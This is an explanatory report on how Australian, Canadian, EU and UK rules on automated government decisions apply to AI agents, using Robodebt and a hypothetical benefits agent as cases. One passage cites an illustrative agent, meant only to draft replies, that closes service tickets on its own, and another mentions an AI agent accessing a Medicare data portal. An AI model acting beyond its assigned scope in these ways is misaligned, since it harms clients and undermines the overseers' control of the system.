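# How public-sector rules on automated decisions apply to AI agents

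## What do these rules govern, and what do AI agents do differently?

Automated decision-making (ADM) is the use of a computer system to make, or help make, a decision about a person or business. Public bodies use it to assess tax, pay benefits, process visa applications and select claims for checking. Australia, Canada, the European Union and the United Kingdom all have rules for ADM, and most of those rules assume a system that takes in facts about someone and produces one result, such as an amount or a risk score. An AI agent instead pursues a goal by choosing and carrying out a series of steps with software tools, under limited supervision. These steps can include querying a database, sending a letter or changing someone's payment record.

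### Administrative decisions and their duties

An administrative decision is a decision by a public body, under legal powers, that affects someone's rights, privileges or interests. Granting a pension counts, and so does refusing a licence or demanding that someone repay a benefit. What happens on the way to the decision is harder to classify. In *Australian Broadcasting Tribunal v Bond* (1990), Australia's High Court held that a decision open to review under the federal judicial review statute will generally be "final or operative and determinative", at least in a practical sense. A finding of fact along the way usually falls short of that. (The same statute also lets courts review conduct leading up to a decision, so preparatory work does not escape altogether.)

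Several duties apply to such decisions. The details vary by country, but the core duties are similar across the jurisdictions discussed here.

The most basic requirement is legal authority. An official can do only what the law allows, and the law often names who may do it. If a statute gives the head of a department the power to raise a debt, only the head or someone with a valid delegation may exercise it. The procedure must also be fair. Before a public body decides against someone, that person should learn the case against them and get a real chance to answer it, and the decision-maker should have no stake in the result. How much fairness requires depends on what the person stands to lose.

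The decision-maker must also weigh the considerations that the statute makes relevant and ignore any others. This matters most where the official has discretion, which is the legal freedom to choose between outcomes based on the circumstances of the case. An official who applies an internal policy to everyone and refuses to consider exceptions has "fettered" that discretion, and a court can set the decision aside even if the outcome was sensible.

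English and Australian common law impose no general duty to give reasons for decisions, though statutes often require them in fields such as social security. Without reasons, a person can hardly tell whether the public body met its other duties, and so whether to seek review. Review takes two main forms. In merits review, another body reconsiders the case and can substitute the correct or preferable decision. In judicial review, a court examines only whether the public body acted lawfully. If it did not, the court will normally send the matter back for a fresh decision.

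Most of the duties just described concern process, and all of them assume that, at some point, someone with the power to decide considered the material and settled the question. *The Agentic State* (Ilves, Kilian and colleagues, 2025), which favours using agents in government, instead envisages a state "driven by outcomes, not process", with back-office agents that pass only unusual cases to people.

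### Three generations of system

The oldest kind of system applies fixed rules that a person wrote in advance, such as reducing a payment by a set amount if income exceeds a threshold. The same facts always give the same result, and a lawyer can compare the rule with the statute before it runs. Errors tend to come from the facts the rule is applied to. In 2025 HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, compared Child Benefit claims with travel records to find claimants who appeared to have left the country and not come back. But a missing record of someone's return is poor evidence that they emigrated. The National Audit Office's *HMRC must apply lessons from innovative attempts to reduce child benefit fraud* reports that HMRC initially suspended 23,794 claims, and by April 2026 had confirmed 59% of them, about 14,000, as eligible.

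Predictive scoring replaces the written rule with a statistical model that finds patterns in past cases and gives each new case a number, usually an estimate of how likely it is to involve fraud or error. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses such a model on requests for advances of Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit. The department's top official told MPs that the model had directly saved less than £5 million over three years by flagging around 7,000 high-risk requests that "a DWP agent" then rejected, as Civil Service World reported in *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?*. The "agent" here is a member of staff, and what counts legally is that a person, not the score alone, refuses the request.

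The DWP has since begun testing a second model, which selects existing Universal Credit claims for review. It has again promised that staff will make all the decisions, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026). Critics worry about bias and about stress for claimants, and they have a point, because a review can be an ordeal for someone who turns out to owe nothing.

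AI agents act on their outputs directly. *The Future of Agentic AI*, a paper from the four UK regulators in the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), contrasts generative AI, which responds to queries, with systems that assess goals, plan workflows and execute actions. A system that only looks up information does not qualify as an agent. Digital Watch's *The future of agentic AI*, an account of UK regulators' thinking, describes the critical feature as a loop of planning and acting, with little or no human intervention at each step. It also sets out five levels of autonomy. A "tool" only reacts, an "assistant" plans a few steps but leaves execution to the user, and an "operator" handles a bounded workflow from end to end once someone has authorised it. The two highest levels are "collaborators" and "autonomous actors".

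Ukraine has the most prominent government deployment of an AI agent in 2026. On 14 May the Ministry of Digital Transformation announced in *Diia.AI on mobile* (2026) that its assistant, which runs on Google's Gemini model, was in open beta in Diia, the state's app for public services. A user types a request for a residency certificate, for an adult or a child, and the agent generates it within minutes. On the Diia web portal it can also issue an income certificate, which arrives in the user's account with an email notification, according to the OECD. The agent can also send an unprompted notice of a traffic fine, with the amount, the date and details of the violation, as Dovhaniuk reported in *“Diia” launched its own AI agent in the application*. It can supply a payment link, but the user makes the payment. The ministry counted 3 million users in the first month, according to EconoTimes'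 *Ukraine's Diia AI Agent Reached 3 Million Citizens in Its First Month* (2026).

The agent has wide reach but modest powers. It acts at a citizen's request or notifies them of a fine, and none of its announced functions involves refusing a claim or stopping a payment. On the five-level scale, it falls somewhere between assistant and operator.

Labels are a poor guide to which kind of system a government has. PYMNTS's *State Governments Turn to AI to Do the Grunt Work* (2026) presents the Kansas labor department's new platform as part of a move to "agentic AI". Machines there took over call transcription and "auto-adjudication", and the second term would fit a simple fixed rule just as well. An agent can also use a fixed formula for one step and a risk score for another, so the older questions about rules and scores still apply.

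### A benefits agent in eight steps

Because the documented agents do so little to people against their will, testing the rules takes a harder case. Suppose that a benefits agency gives an AI agent the goal of finding and correcting overpayments, together with access to the payment system, a link to the tax office and the power to send letters. Staff can watch it work and can intervene, but they do not approve each step. In a typical case the agent:

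1. notices a mismatch between payroll data and the income that a recipient declared;
2. fetches tax records;
3. matches those records to the recipient;
4. estimates the recipient's income for each fortnight;
5. writes to the recipient, asking for an explanation by a deadline;
6. suspends payment if no reply arrives;
7. raises a debt for the amount it calculates as overpaid;
8. refers the debt to a collector.

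The example is hypothetical, but HMRC's checks already ran from a data match to a suspension. An agent would connect the steps, so that nobody at the agency need handle the file between the first and the last. That goes well beyond current Canadian advice. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Use of Agentic Artificial Intelligence* describes agents as best suited in many settings to tightly scoped internal work, with accountable public servants making final decisions and authorising consequential actions.

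The duties above seem to apply very unevenly across the steps. Step 7 is a standard administrative decision. It creates a liability, so it needs legal authority, and the recipient will want reasons and a way to seek review. Step 6 also exercises a power, but only provisionally. Step 5 determines whether the procedure is fair, because the letter gives the recipient their only chance to respond before the money stops. Steps 1 to 4 produce the figure that all the later steps depend on, though they look like clerical work. Step 4 may also raise a less obvious legal question about whether the statute allows the agency to act on an estimate at all.

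### Where the example strains the rules

Rules that centre on a single decision are hard to apply to the benefits agent for four reasons: it has effects before any final decision, it chooses its steps as it runs, it uses other bodies' systems, and its small steps can add up to serious harm.

At step 6 the recipient loses the payment while it is still legally undecided whether she received too much. A right that begins only with the final decision comes too late to help with that month's rent. In Britain, a claimant ordinarily cannot appeal to a tribunal against a suspension, only against the entitlement decision that follows. The case for suspending early is that continued payments to someone who is not entitled become a larger debt later. HMRC put Child Benefit overpayments from fraud and error at £270 million for 2024-25. Sir Geoffrey Clifton-Brown, who chairs parliament's Public Accounts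 Committee, praised the idea of using travel data but called its first rollout "deeply distressing" for families who wrongly lost payments, as Civil Service World reported in *HMRC ‘must learn lessons’ from botched crackdown on Child Benefit fraud*. By the end of April 2026 HMRC had paid 51 claimants a total of £3,200 in compensation, or about £63 each. Those suspensions came from a single data match, whereas an agent could start suspensions continuously, case by case.

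The list of eight steps is also only one possible run. Faced with two tax records under similar names, the agent might query a third database, pick the likelier record, or write to the recipient first, and nobody fixed that choice in advance. A reviewer can read the logic of a fixed rule before launch, and an analyst can test a scoring model on old cases. Before launching an agent, an agency can examine its goal, instructions and tools and try it on sample cases, but it cannot list every route the agent will take. The Canadian guide warns that an agent may pursue the wrong objective, take shortcuts or automate a step that needed judgment, even when its instructions seem clear. Limiting the agent's tools helps, because an agent with no means of raising a debt cannot reach step 7 by any route. The agency can then argue that the route matters less than the outcome, but that argument is weaker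 for steps 2 to 5, where the route determines what evidence the agency holds and what the recipient hears about it.

Other bodies' systems are involved at steps 2 and 8. The tax office collected its records for its own purposes and reporting periods, and may not know that a benefits agent now uses them as proof of fortnightly income. If a record is wrong, the recipient may have to correct it in one place and undo its consequences in two others. Governments want more such connections. The UK government's *AI helpers could coach people into careers and help them move home* describes a possible agent that would update a driving licence address, register someone with a doctor and put them on the right electoral roll, within a programme that could go nationwide from late 2027. The citizen would request these changes, which removes much of the legal difficulty but not the problem of tracing an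 error. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026), summarising a report by the UK's data protection regulator, notes that people cannot always see how information flows through a chain of tools, which makes it harder for individuals to use their data rights.

Unplanned effects can also arise inside a single office. In an illustrative case from the Canadian guide, an agent that is meant only to draft replies to service requests starts closing them during a busy period. This happens because the ticketing system can mark a case as resolved when certain replies go out. Some clients get incomplete service, and employees have to reopen their cases.

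Arithmetic partly explains the last feature. Suppose that each of the eight steps is correct 99% of the time and that errors are independent. The chance of an error-free run is then 0.99 to the eighth power, or about 92%, so roughly one file in thirteen contains a mistake. The DWP serves around 23 million people, according to the National Audit Office's *DWP's approach to innovation*. If the agent opened files on just 1% of them, nearly 18,000 files would contain at least one error. Many of those errors would be harmless, but real errors are not independent, which can make the consequences worse. If step 3 attaches a stranger's tax record to the file, the agent can do every other step correctly and still send a debt collector to someone who owes nothing. A query, a match or a letter, taken alone, looks too minor for a safeguard that applies only to "significant" decisions. Having an employee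 approve every step would catch some of these errors, but agencies may not have enough employees. A US Agriculture Department IT official called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" after staffing cuts, as Will reported in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts* (2026).

### The main frameworks

The frameworks differ most in what triggers them. In the EU, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to a solely automated decision (one in which no person has meaningful involvement) that has legal or similarly significant effects. The EU's AI Act of 2024 depends instead on the system and its use, and it classes AI that public authorities use to evaluate eligibility for essential benefits as high-risk. In the UK, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the inherited version of Article 22 with a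 more permissive regime that allows most solely automated decisions, subject to safeguards. The UK government also requires central departments to publish a record of any algorithmic tool that deals directly with citizens or significantly influences decisions about them, with narrow exemptions. Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires federal departments to complete an impact assessment before they use a system. This is a structured review of the system's risks that sets the safeguards it needs. Australia relies on deeming provisions (clauses in individual statutes that treat a computer's output as the decision of a named official), a government-wide policy on AI, and the reforms that followed Robodebt, a scheme that unlawfully raised debts against hundreds of thousands of benefit recipients.

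## What did Robodebt show, and what has Australia changed since?

Robodebt was an Australian government scheme that compared tax records with the earnings that benefit recipients had declared, and raised debts for the apparent differences. Its software followed fixed rules and used no AI, but its steps were close to those of the benefits agent: a data match, an estimate of fortnightly income, a letter, a debt and finally a debt collector. The estimate was often wrong, and the later steps seldom caught the error.

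### How the scheme produced a debt

Centrelink, the agency that pays Australian benefits, bases each fortnight's payment on what the recipient earned in that fortnight. For the years Robodebt covered, the tax office usually held only one figure per job per year. Where the two sets of records disagreed, the recipient might have hidden some wages, but an employer might also have entered the wrong dates, or the recipient might have worked for only part of the year.

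Staff used to resolve most such mismatches by asking the recipient or the employer for payslips. Robodebt replaced much of that work with a letter telling the recipient to go online and confirm or correct the annual figure. If the recipient did not respond, or confirmed the total without giving fortnightly details, the software spread the total evenly over the employment period the employer had reported, a method called income averaging. Hall & Wilcox's *Automated decision-making*, a law firm's account of the scheme, dates it to 2016–2019 and describes the debts as based on averaged income data.

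Suppose someone earns A$2,000 in each of 13 fortnights, then loses her job and earns nothing during 13 fortnights on benefit. She truthfully declares zero income for each fortnight on benefit, but the software spreads her annual income of A$26,000 evenly over 26 fortnights and assumes she earned A$1,000 in each. Under a simplified income test that ignores the first A$150 of fortnightly earnings and cuts the benefit by 50 cents for each further dollar, this reduces her entitlement by A$425 a fortnight. Over 13 fortnights she appears to owe A$5,525, although she owes nothing. Going online to confirm, correctly, that she earned A$26,000 that year would not have helped her.

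Averaging is reliable only when someone earns about the same amount every fortnight, and many people who move on and off benefits do not. It can also underestimate what someone earned while on benefit. If the same woman had earned her A$2,000 while on benefit and hidden it, averaging would have counted only half of it. The method was therefore unfair to honest people and poor at catching cheats.

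When the Federal Court approved a class action settlement in 2021, it put the debts asserted under Robodebt at about A$1.76 billion, against some 433,000 people. *Robodebt*, an account by the Australian Greens, a political party, gives 453,000 people and a peak of 20,000 debt notices a week in 2017. The weekly figure fits the letters that opened reviews better than it fits debts, because 20,000 debts a week would have reached everyone affected in under six months. An early proposal had suggested the scheme would save A$1.5 billion, but after refunds and other expenses it cost the government a net A$565 million, according to a Royal Commission figure that the Greens cite.

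### Why the debts were unlawful

Under Australian social security law, a person owes a debt for overpayment only if they received more than they were entitled to, and entitlement depends on their income in each fortnight. An annual average is not evidence of that income. In *Amato v Commonwealth* (2019), the Federal Court declared one averaged debt invalid because the decision-maker had no information capable of showing that the recipient owed it. The government had conceded the point, so the court made its orders by consent, without hearing full argument. The scheme ended in mid-2020.

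For Australian benefits at least, this settles the question about estimates at step 4 of the benefits agent. Social security law already had a deeming provision for computer-made decisions, which authorised the department to automate but did not make up for the missing evidence. A debt would have been equally invalid if an official had averaged the same figures by hand. An agent today would have better data because most Australian employers now report wages each payday, although a pay period can still straddle two benefit fortnights. Even with a more sophisticated estimate, the agency would still need proof of what the person earned in the fortnight in question.

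The other flaw was that Robodebt reversed the burden of proof. The law required the department to satisfy itself that a debt existed, but in practice recipients had to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips from several years earlier and from an employer that might no longer exist. The Human Technology Institute's *Use of ADM by Government* (2025), a submission from a university research centre in Sydney, argues that automation should not reverse the burden of proof and that individuals should not "bear the brunt" of its errors.

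The benefits agent reverses the burden in the same way at step 6, when it suspends payment because the recipient has not replied. The recipient may have something to hide, but they may also have been in hospital, or the agency may have an old address. Suspension has a practical justification, because an agency that could never act without a reply would reward people for ignoring it. But suspending a payment to get someone's attention is different from treating their silence as proof of income, and a system that goes straight from step 6 to step 7 does both.

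### What the Royal Commission found

The government appointed a Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, under Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland. According to Information Age's *Crude and cruel shameful robodebt findings laid bare*, the commission considered 1,092 submissions and heard from 115 witnesses. In its July 2023 report, it called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

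Much of the report is about people who had reason to doubt that averaging was lawful. In late 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers in the Department of Social Services advised that averaging did not fit the legislation. In 2018 an outside firm reached a similar view in draft advice, but the department never asked the firm to finalise it. Several recommendations respond to this, including one that the department record its reasons if it leaves legal advice in draft.

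Merits review helped some individuals but did not stop the scheme. Terry Carney, a law professor who then sat on the federal review tribunal, ruled against averaged debts in 2017. Centrelink did not appeal. The tribunal did not publish first-instance decisions of this kind, so other recipients and their lawyers could not easily learn of them, and the department continued as before. The Commission recommended that the tribunal's successor publish first-instance social security decisions with significant legal conclusions. When an automated system repeats an error, a ruling in one case helps the next person only if someone applies it to the software.

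The Commission found that the scheme's unfairness and probable illegality became apparent at the beginning of 2017. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023) lists 220,439 reviews under the versions of the scheme used before 2017 and 928,751 under those used after. So about four-fifths of the reviews came when ministers and senior officials had good reason to stop. The Commission found that the government instead chose to "double down" and attack its critics in the media.

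IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* records that the Commission considered "removing the human element" a key factor in the harm. According to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*, the Commission also called the system "extremely rigid" because it would keep applying its coded rules until a person changed them. Both points seem right, but legal advice and tribunal review, which were still done by people, also failed as protections. Automation increased the scale of the harm, because an unlawful practice that a small compliance team could have applied to a limited number of files reached hundreds of thousands of people.

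Two of the recommendations of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) deal with ADM in general, and their wording is milder than later accounts often suggest. Recommendation 17.1 is that the federal government "should consider legislative reform" to create a consistent legal framework for automation in government services. Where agencies use ADM, affected people should have a clear path to review, departmental websites should explain in plain language how the process works, and agencies should make business rules and algorithms available for independent experts to examine. Recommendation 17.2 is that the government consider setting up a body, or expanding an existing one, to monitor and audit the technical side of ADM along with its fairness, bias and usability.

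Publishing the business rules would have exposed Robodebt's flaw quickly, since the income-averaging formula fits in one line. Publishing an AI agent's rules would reveal less, because an expert would also need records of what the agent did in real cases to assess it.

The Commission also recommended getting legal advice on the whole data exchange between the benefits agency and the tax office, which is step 2 in the example. It said the benefits agency should give people ample opportunity to challenge a proposed debt before referring it for recovery, and should hold off recovery while a debt is under review or in dispute, unless legislation expressly provides otherwise. An agent that moved from step 7 to step 8 without a pause would go against that recommendation even if the debt were correct.

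### The government's response

In November 2023 the government accepted, or accepted in principle, 56 recommendations. It accepted both ADM recommendations outright. The Commission's website lists 57 recommendations, apparently because it includes a closing observation, which the government rejected, that parliament should end the special secrecy of Cabinet documents.

The government's agreement to "consider" a law commits it to very little, but elsewhere in the same document the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet recorded a commitment to develop a "comprehensive and consistent legal framework" for ADM in line with the Commission's principles. The government was vaguer than the Commission about openness. Its reply, as summarised in the Australian Government's *Robodebt Royal Commission Implementation update* (2024), refers to transparency that would enable independent scrutiny but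 does not repeat the call for agencies to make business rules and algorithms available.

By the November 2024 update, the government had marked many recommendations as implemented. For example, it had obtained outside legal advice that the payroll data exchanges between the tax office and the benefits agency were lawful. That advice covered confidentiality, tax file numbers and privacy, so it would help with step 2 of the benefits agent but not with the use of the data at step 4. Recommendations 17.1 and 17.2 were still "ongoing".

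The Attorney-General's Department consulted on its paper *Use of automated decision-making by government* (2024) from 13 November 2024 to 15 January 2025. The paper includes a section on "decisions" and "administrative action", so the department was at least aware that the choice between them matters. Seven months after the consultation closed, the department's summary of the process, *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2025), still described it as "considering the development" of a framework.

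In the meantime, Australia has continued to deal with ADM one statute at a time. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026), written for officials who commission new legislation, says that provisions authorising ADM should include transparency measures and safeguards. The guidance should improve new laws, but it does not bind parliament or change older provisions, including the one that covered Robodebt's computers.

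In July 2026 the government gave the Attorney-General the job of leading work on a framework for ADM in federal agencies, as one of five priorities for AI safety, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*. By September, 34 months after the government accepted this task in recommendation 17.1, it had still introduced no reforms. A spokesperson for Attorney-General Michelle Rowland said the department was "continuing to consult widely", according to Kyabram Free Press' *Push for path to appeal computer determined health care*.

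A narrower duty to disclose some automated decisions in privacy policies takes effect on 10 December 2026. In November the government proposed an AI safety regulator after an AI agent had accessed a Medicare data portal, as iTnews' *Gov proposes AI safety regulator* reported. Such a regulator might not be the body that recommendation 17.2 describes. Robodebt contained no AI, so a body with powers only over AI would have had no authority over it.

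The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, already oversees such cases. A 2024 bill proposed a legal duty for agency heads to help with the Ombudsman's investigations, and stronger powers for the office to obtain information. Fletcher (2024), in *Second Reading Speech*, responded that the opposition understood agency heads generally gave that help already. The Commission evidently thought this was not enough without a legal duty.

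In *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, Carney assesses how well the legal changes made or planned since the scheme guard against a repeat. He concludes that they protect individual rights better than before and show some promise, as yet untested, against mass harm. He thinks they do little about the deeper structural causes. His experience on the tribunal supports the distinction between protecting individuals and preventing mass harm, since he could set aside a debt but could not stop the income averaging.

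### A second chain: the Targeted Compliance Framework

The Targeted Compliance Framework has applied since 2018 to people who must look for work or attend appointments in return for unemployment payments. Like Robodebt, it is a chain of fixed rules. If someone misses a requirement without a valid reason, the system suspends their payment and records a demerit. The payment resumes, with arrears, once they do what was required. Someone who collects five demerits within six months enters a "penalty zone" if staff then confirm that their requirements are suitable. There, the first failure without a reasonable excuse costs half of a fortnight's payment, and the second costs all of it. The third cancels the payment and brings a four-week wait before it can start again. Someone on A$800 a fortnight who incurred all three penalties would lose A$400, then A$800, then A$1,600.

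Each step depends on the ones before it. If an appointment is wrongly recorded as missed, the recipient's payment is suspended. The recipient can usually end the suspension within days, but the error may also leave a demerit that counts towards a cancellation months later. Few people would appeal over one demerit. The problem of small steps adding up therefore already exists in a system far simpler than an AI agent.

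In August 2025 the Ombudsman reported on automated payment cancellations. Parliament had changed the law in 2022 to give decision-makers discretion over whether to cancel a payment, which required them to consider the person's circumstances first. The software went on cancelling as before, and between April 2022 and July 2024 the government cancelled 964 people's payments without the consideration the law required. The Royal Commission's point about rigidity applies here too, although these rules were lawful when the programmers wrote them. An AI agent with access to current legislation might have picked up the amendment, but it would then have had to weigh each person's circumstances itself, which raises the separate question of whether it had the legal power to do so.

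The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations began pausing the heavier penalties in July 2024, but the short suspensions that come first continued. *'Flawed and dangerous' welfare compliance reboot* (Brookes, 2026) reported on 20 October 2026 that some of the most severe penalties would resume the following week. The department argued that it was putting in place the "necessary IT changes" and "improved guidance and training". Advocates for recipients replied that the government had not shown how it had fixed the unfair and unlawful decisions, and they objected to the whole scheme.

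The department may well have repaired the software, but recipients have little way of knowing, and the last error went on for more than two years. If the government had legislated recommendation 17.1 with the Commission's three safeguards, outside experts could have checked the new business rules against the statute before the penalties resumed. The advocates' wider objection would remain, because a correctly coded penalty can still leave someone without rent money.

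### The Chaney bill

Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced the Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill on 7 September 2026. It grew out of her March policy paper, *Automated Decision-Making in Government* (Chaney, 2026), which called for a mandatory framework with transparency requirements, controls on individual decisions, and provisions for review and oversight. Her statement on the bill, *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026), reports that nearly 80% of the people she surveyed want mandatory rules. Her consultation involved a little over 760 constituents in one electorate, so the result is better evidence of opinion there than across the country.

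Chaney argues that the government fixes "one broken system at a time". Her main example is an aged-care tool whose results assessors could not override, and she told parliament that similar automation was spreading to disability support under the National Disability Insurance Scheme, according to The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* (2026). She accepts that automation can handle routine, rule-based decisions faster and more consistently than people. In *Chaney dubious about devil in the AI detail* (2026), an August article, she went further and said that the government had put no policy in place to make another Robodebt less likely. That is too harsh, given the other recommendations the government has carried out, but it is fair on recommendations 17.1 and 17.2.

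The government is unlikely to support the bill, and it has a large majority in the lower house. A government spokesperson told the Kyabram Free Press that it is preparing its own framework because it wants one that is "appropriate, effective, and durable". This reason has some merit, because a single law would apply to tax, visas, pensions and environmental permits, and a badly written definition could either slow down harmless automation or miss the harmful kind. But the department has had the consultation responses since January 2025, and Chaney replied by presenting her bill as an example of how to write such a framework.

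The *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* would regulate automation authorised by other laws and create no new power to automate, according to an outline on OPAX (2026), an independent site that tracks the Australian parliament. The outline is machine-written, and OPAX warns that such outlines can contain errors. An agency that wanted an AI agent to raise debts would therefore still need authority from social security law. The bill would also prohibit unlawful automation, but this adds little on its own because Robodebt was already unlawful without it.

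The procedures around that prohibition matter more. An agency would have to assess the risks before automating, which for Robodebt would have meant someone writing down where the fortnightly figure came from. But the department's lawyers had spotted the problem in 2014, and the department went ahead anyway. An internal assessment helps most when an outsider can see it or act on it, so the bill's public register of systems and the audit role it would give the Ombudsman may be more important than the assessment itself. They would also meet much of recommendation 17.2.

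The bill would generally stop agencies from automating discretionary judgements, with some exceptions, as the Human Technology Institute had also urged. After the 2022 amendment, the 964 cancellations look like the kind of case this rule is meant to prevent. For high-risk automation, the bill would require that a person be able to override the result. Staff in the benefits example can already intervene, so the agency might claim to comply even if nobody looked at most of the files.

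The bill applies to "significant" instances of "automated administrative action". In Australian public law, "action" normally covers more than "decision". The Ombudsman, for instance, can investigate action on a matter of administration whether or not it amounts to a decision that a court would review. If the bill's definition follows that usage, steps 5 to 8 (writing to the recipient, suspending payment, raising the debt and referring it to a collector) would all be administrative action. This would be an advance on rules that apply only once a final decision has been made.

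The word "significant" then limits which steps qualify. Step 7 should easily qualify. Step 6 should too, although an agency could argue that a suspension is temporary and reversible. Step 5 is harder because a letter changes nobody's entitlement. It matters because of the deadline it sets and what the agent does when that deadline passes. At step 8, the amount of the debt stays the same, but the recipient's experience of it changes greatly. The agency would probably say the referral merely enforces a debt that it had already explained.

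Even if steps 5 and 8 count, the recipient may gain little. According to OPAX, the duties to notify people and give them a meaningful explanation apply when an automated "decision" affects someone. The recipient could then find out how the agent calculated the debt, but perhaps not why it wrote to an old address or sent the file to a collector that week.

A drafter could avoid most of this by treating the whole run, from the first mismatch to the referral, as one automated action. The risk assessment would then have to cover the income estimate and the deadline as well as the debt, and an explanation would have to trace the file from start to finish. If each step counts separately, an agency could register only the debt-raising step as automated and treat the letters as ordinary correspondence. Robodebt's letters also looked like ordinary correspondence, and people who never answered them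 missed their only chance to stop the averaging.

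## What must Australian agencies disclose and control when they use agents?

Australia's general framework for automated decision-making is still unfinished, so federal agencies that want to use AI agents must follow narrower rules. From 10 December 2026, the Privacy Act requires agencies to describe some of their automated decisions in their privacy policies. Controls on agents come mostly from the government's own AI policy and technical standards, which give no enforceable rights to the people the agents deal with.

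### The new privacy duty

The Privacy Act 1988 contains 13 Australian Privacy Principles, which apply to federal agencies and to organisations with an annual turnover above A$3 million. The Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC) enforces them. Parliament added principles 1.7 to 1.9 in 2024 and gave everyone two years to prepare. As the OAIC's *Automated Decision-Making Transparency Obligation (APP 1) Issues Paper* (2026) explains, the duty applies when three conditions hold:

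1. the agency has arranged for a computer program to make a decision, or to do something "substantially and directly related" to making one;
2. the decision could reasonably be expected to significantly affect someone's rights or interests;
3. the program uses personal information about that person in doing so.

The privacy policy must then list the kinds of personal information that such programs use, the kinds of decisions they make alone, and the kinds they contribute to in that substantial and direct way. For the benefits agent, two or three sentences might be enough. They would list payroll data, tax records and contact details, and disclose that software suspends payments and raises debts without human involvement.

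Under Principle 1.9, making a decision includes failing to make one, so the duty also applies if the recipient replies and the agent never lifts the suspension. Under the OAIC's *APP Guidelines APP 1 Open and transparent management of personal information* (2025), the duty covers decisions made from 10 December 2026, even if the agency set up the program earlier.

Parliament intended "computer program" to be broad, and the official explanation of the 2024 law mentions pre-programmed rules as well as AI. The Governance Institute of Australia, a professional body, asked the regulator in *OAIC Automated Decision Making privacy reforms* (2026) to narrow the term to programs that "think, act or learn autonomously". The narrower term would still have covered agents but might have excluded a fixed formula like Robodebt's, which seems a good reason to keep the broad definition.

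The regulator, the OAIC, announced its guidance on 30 September in *New resources on transparency for use of AI and automated decision-making* (2026). Allens' *Automated decision making transparency* (2026), a law firm's briefing, points out that the guidance is not binding but shows how the OAIC will read the duty. HopgoodGanim Lawyers' *The looming December 2026 privacy changes* says the programs covered can include rule-based software, automated workflows, generative AI tools and spreadsheets with automated formulas. Neither that list nor the May issues paper mentions agents, but an agent is plainly a computer program. It is harder to tell which of its steps meet the rest of the test.

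### Which steps are "substantially and directly related" to a decision?

The official explanation of the law defines "substantially" and "directly" separately. A program's contribution is substantial if it is a key factor in facilitating a person's decision, and direct if it has a direct connection with making that decision. The OAIC gives examples using Microsoft Excel. A formula that scores callers to a domestic violence hotline to help staff decide whom to attend to first meets both tests. A formula that only works out someone's age from a date of birth may be directly related to a decision, but it is not substantially related.

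An agency could argue that the age example also covers step 4 of the benefits agent, the income estimate, because dividing a total by a number of fortnights, as Robodebt did, is as simple as subtracting dates. The better view is that how a number is used matters more than how hard it is to calculate. Someone's age is usually one undisputed fact among several, whereas the fortnightly estimate almost entirely determines the debt.

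The example closest to an agent is a fictional aged-care agency whose staff use a chatbot to summarise applicants' profiles and recommend who is eligible, then make the final decision themselves. The OAIC asked for views on whether this counts. The Law Council of Australia's *Automated Decision Making Transparency Obligation (APP 1)* (2026), a submission from the legal profession's national body, argues that it does, because staff base their decision on the recommendation. The Law Council thought the connection might be weaker if the chatbot only pointed staff to the documents they should read. According to HopgoodGanim Lawyers, the September guidance similarly accepts that a program can count even when a person signs off. This depends on how far that person relies on the output, whether they can override it, and how closely the program fits into the decision process.

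These examples put a person at the end of the process. In the benefits example nobody approves the debt, so the program makes the decisions at steps 6 and 7 alone, and the "substantially and directly" test matters only for the other steps. Clarke, Dawson and colleagues (2026), lawyers writing for businesses about the issues paper, warned that the test may be hard to apply to decisions with several stages. On the wording and the regulator's examples, the eight steps probably fall out like this:

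| Step | Does it count? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Notices a mismatch | Arguable | It selects whom the agency investigates, but several steps separate it from the debt |
| 2. Fetches tax records | Probably not alone | Retrieving a file involves no assessment of the person |
| 3. Matches the records | Arguable | It looks clerical, yet it settles whose income the agency uses |
| 4. Estimates income | Yes | The estimate is the key factor in the debt |
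| 5. Writes to the recipient | Arguable | Drafting a letter generally does not count, but this one sets the deadline for suspension |
| 6. Suspends payment | Yes, as a decision | It stops the recipient's income |
| 7. Raises a debt | Yes, as a decision | It creates a liability |
| 8. Refers the debt | Probably | It can affect finances and reputation, though the agency may call it mere enforcement |

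The doubtful rows matter less if the agency treats the agent as one program. Step 7 then triggers the duty for the whole program, and the policy must cover the kinds of personal information the program uses, including the tax records from step 2. But developers can also build such a system from several cooperating agents. An agency might then argue that the agent that matches names at step 3 is a separate program with no direct connection to any decision. If that argument succeeded, the policy would not have to mention the program that attached a stranger's tax record to the recipient's file.

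Steps 5 and 8 also depend on what "decision" means, which the OAIC did not settle in the issues paper. It set out both the definition in the Administrative Review Tribunal Act, which extends to "doing or refusing to do any other act or thing", and the narrower test from *Bond*. The letter and the referral might be decisions in their own right under the first definition, but probably not under the second. The Law Council noted that a Federal Court majority held in *Pintarich* that a reviewable decision requires a human mental process, and that the privacy principles could be read the same way. That reading would be odd, since principle 1.8 expressly refers to decisions made "solely" by computer programs.

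Whoever "arranged for" the program is responsible for it, even if another organisation hosts it. In the OAIC's examples, an employer that lets staff draft performance assessments with an AI chat tool may have arranged for its use, while a company that only maintains a fraud detection system may simply be operating it. The benefits agency would therefore have to account for an agent it bought from a supplier. Allens recommends auditing every program involved in decisions, including third-party tools. The agency would have to repeat the audit whenever it gave its agent a new tool.

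### What the duty does not provide

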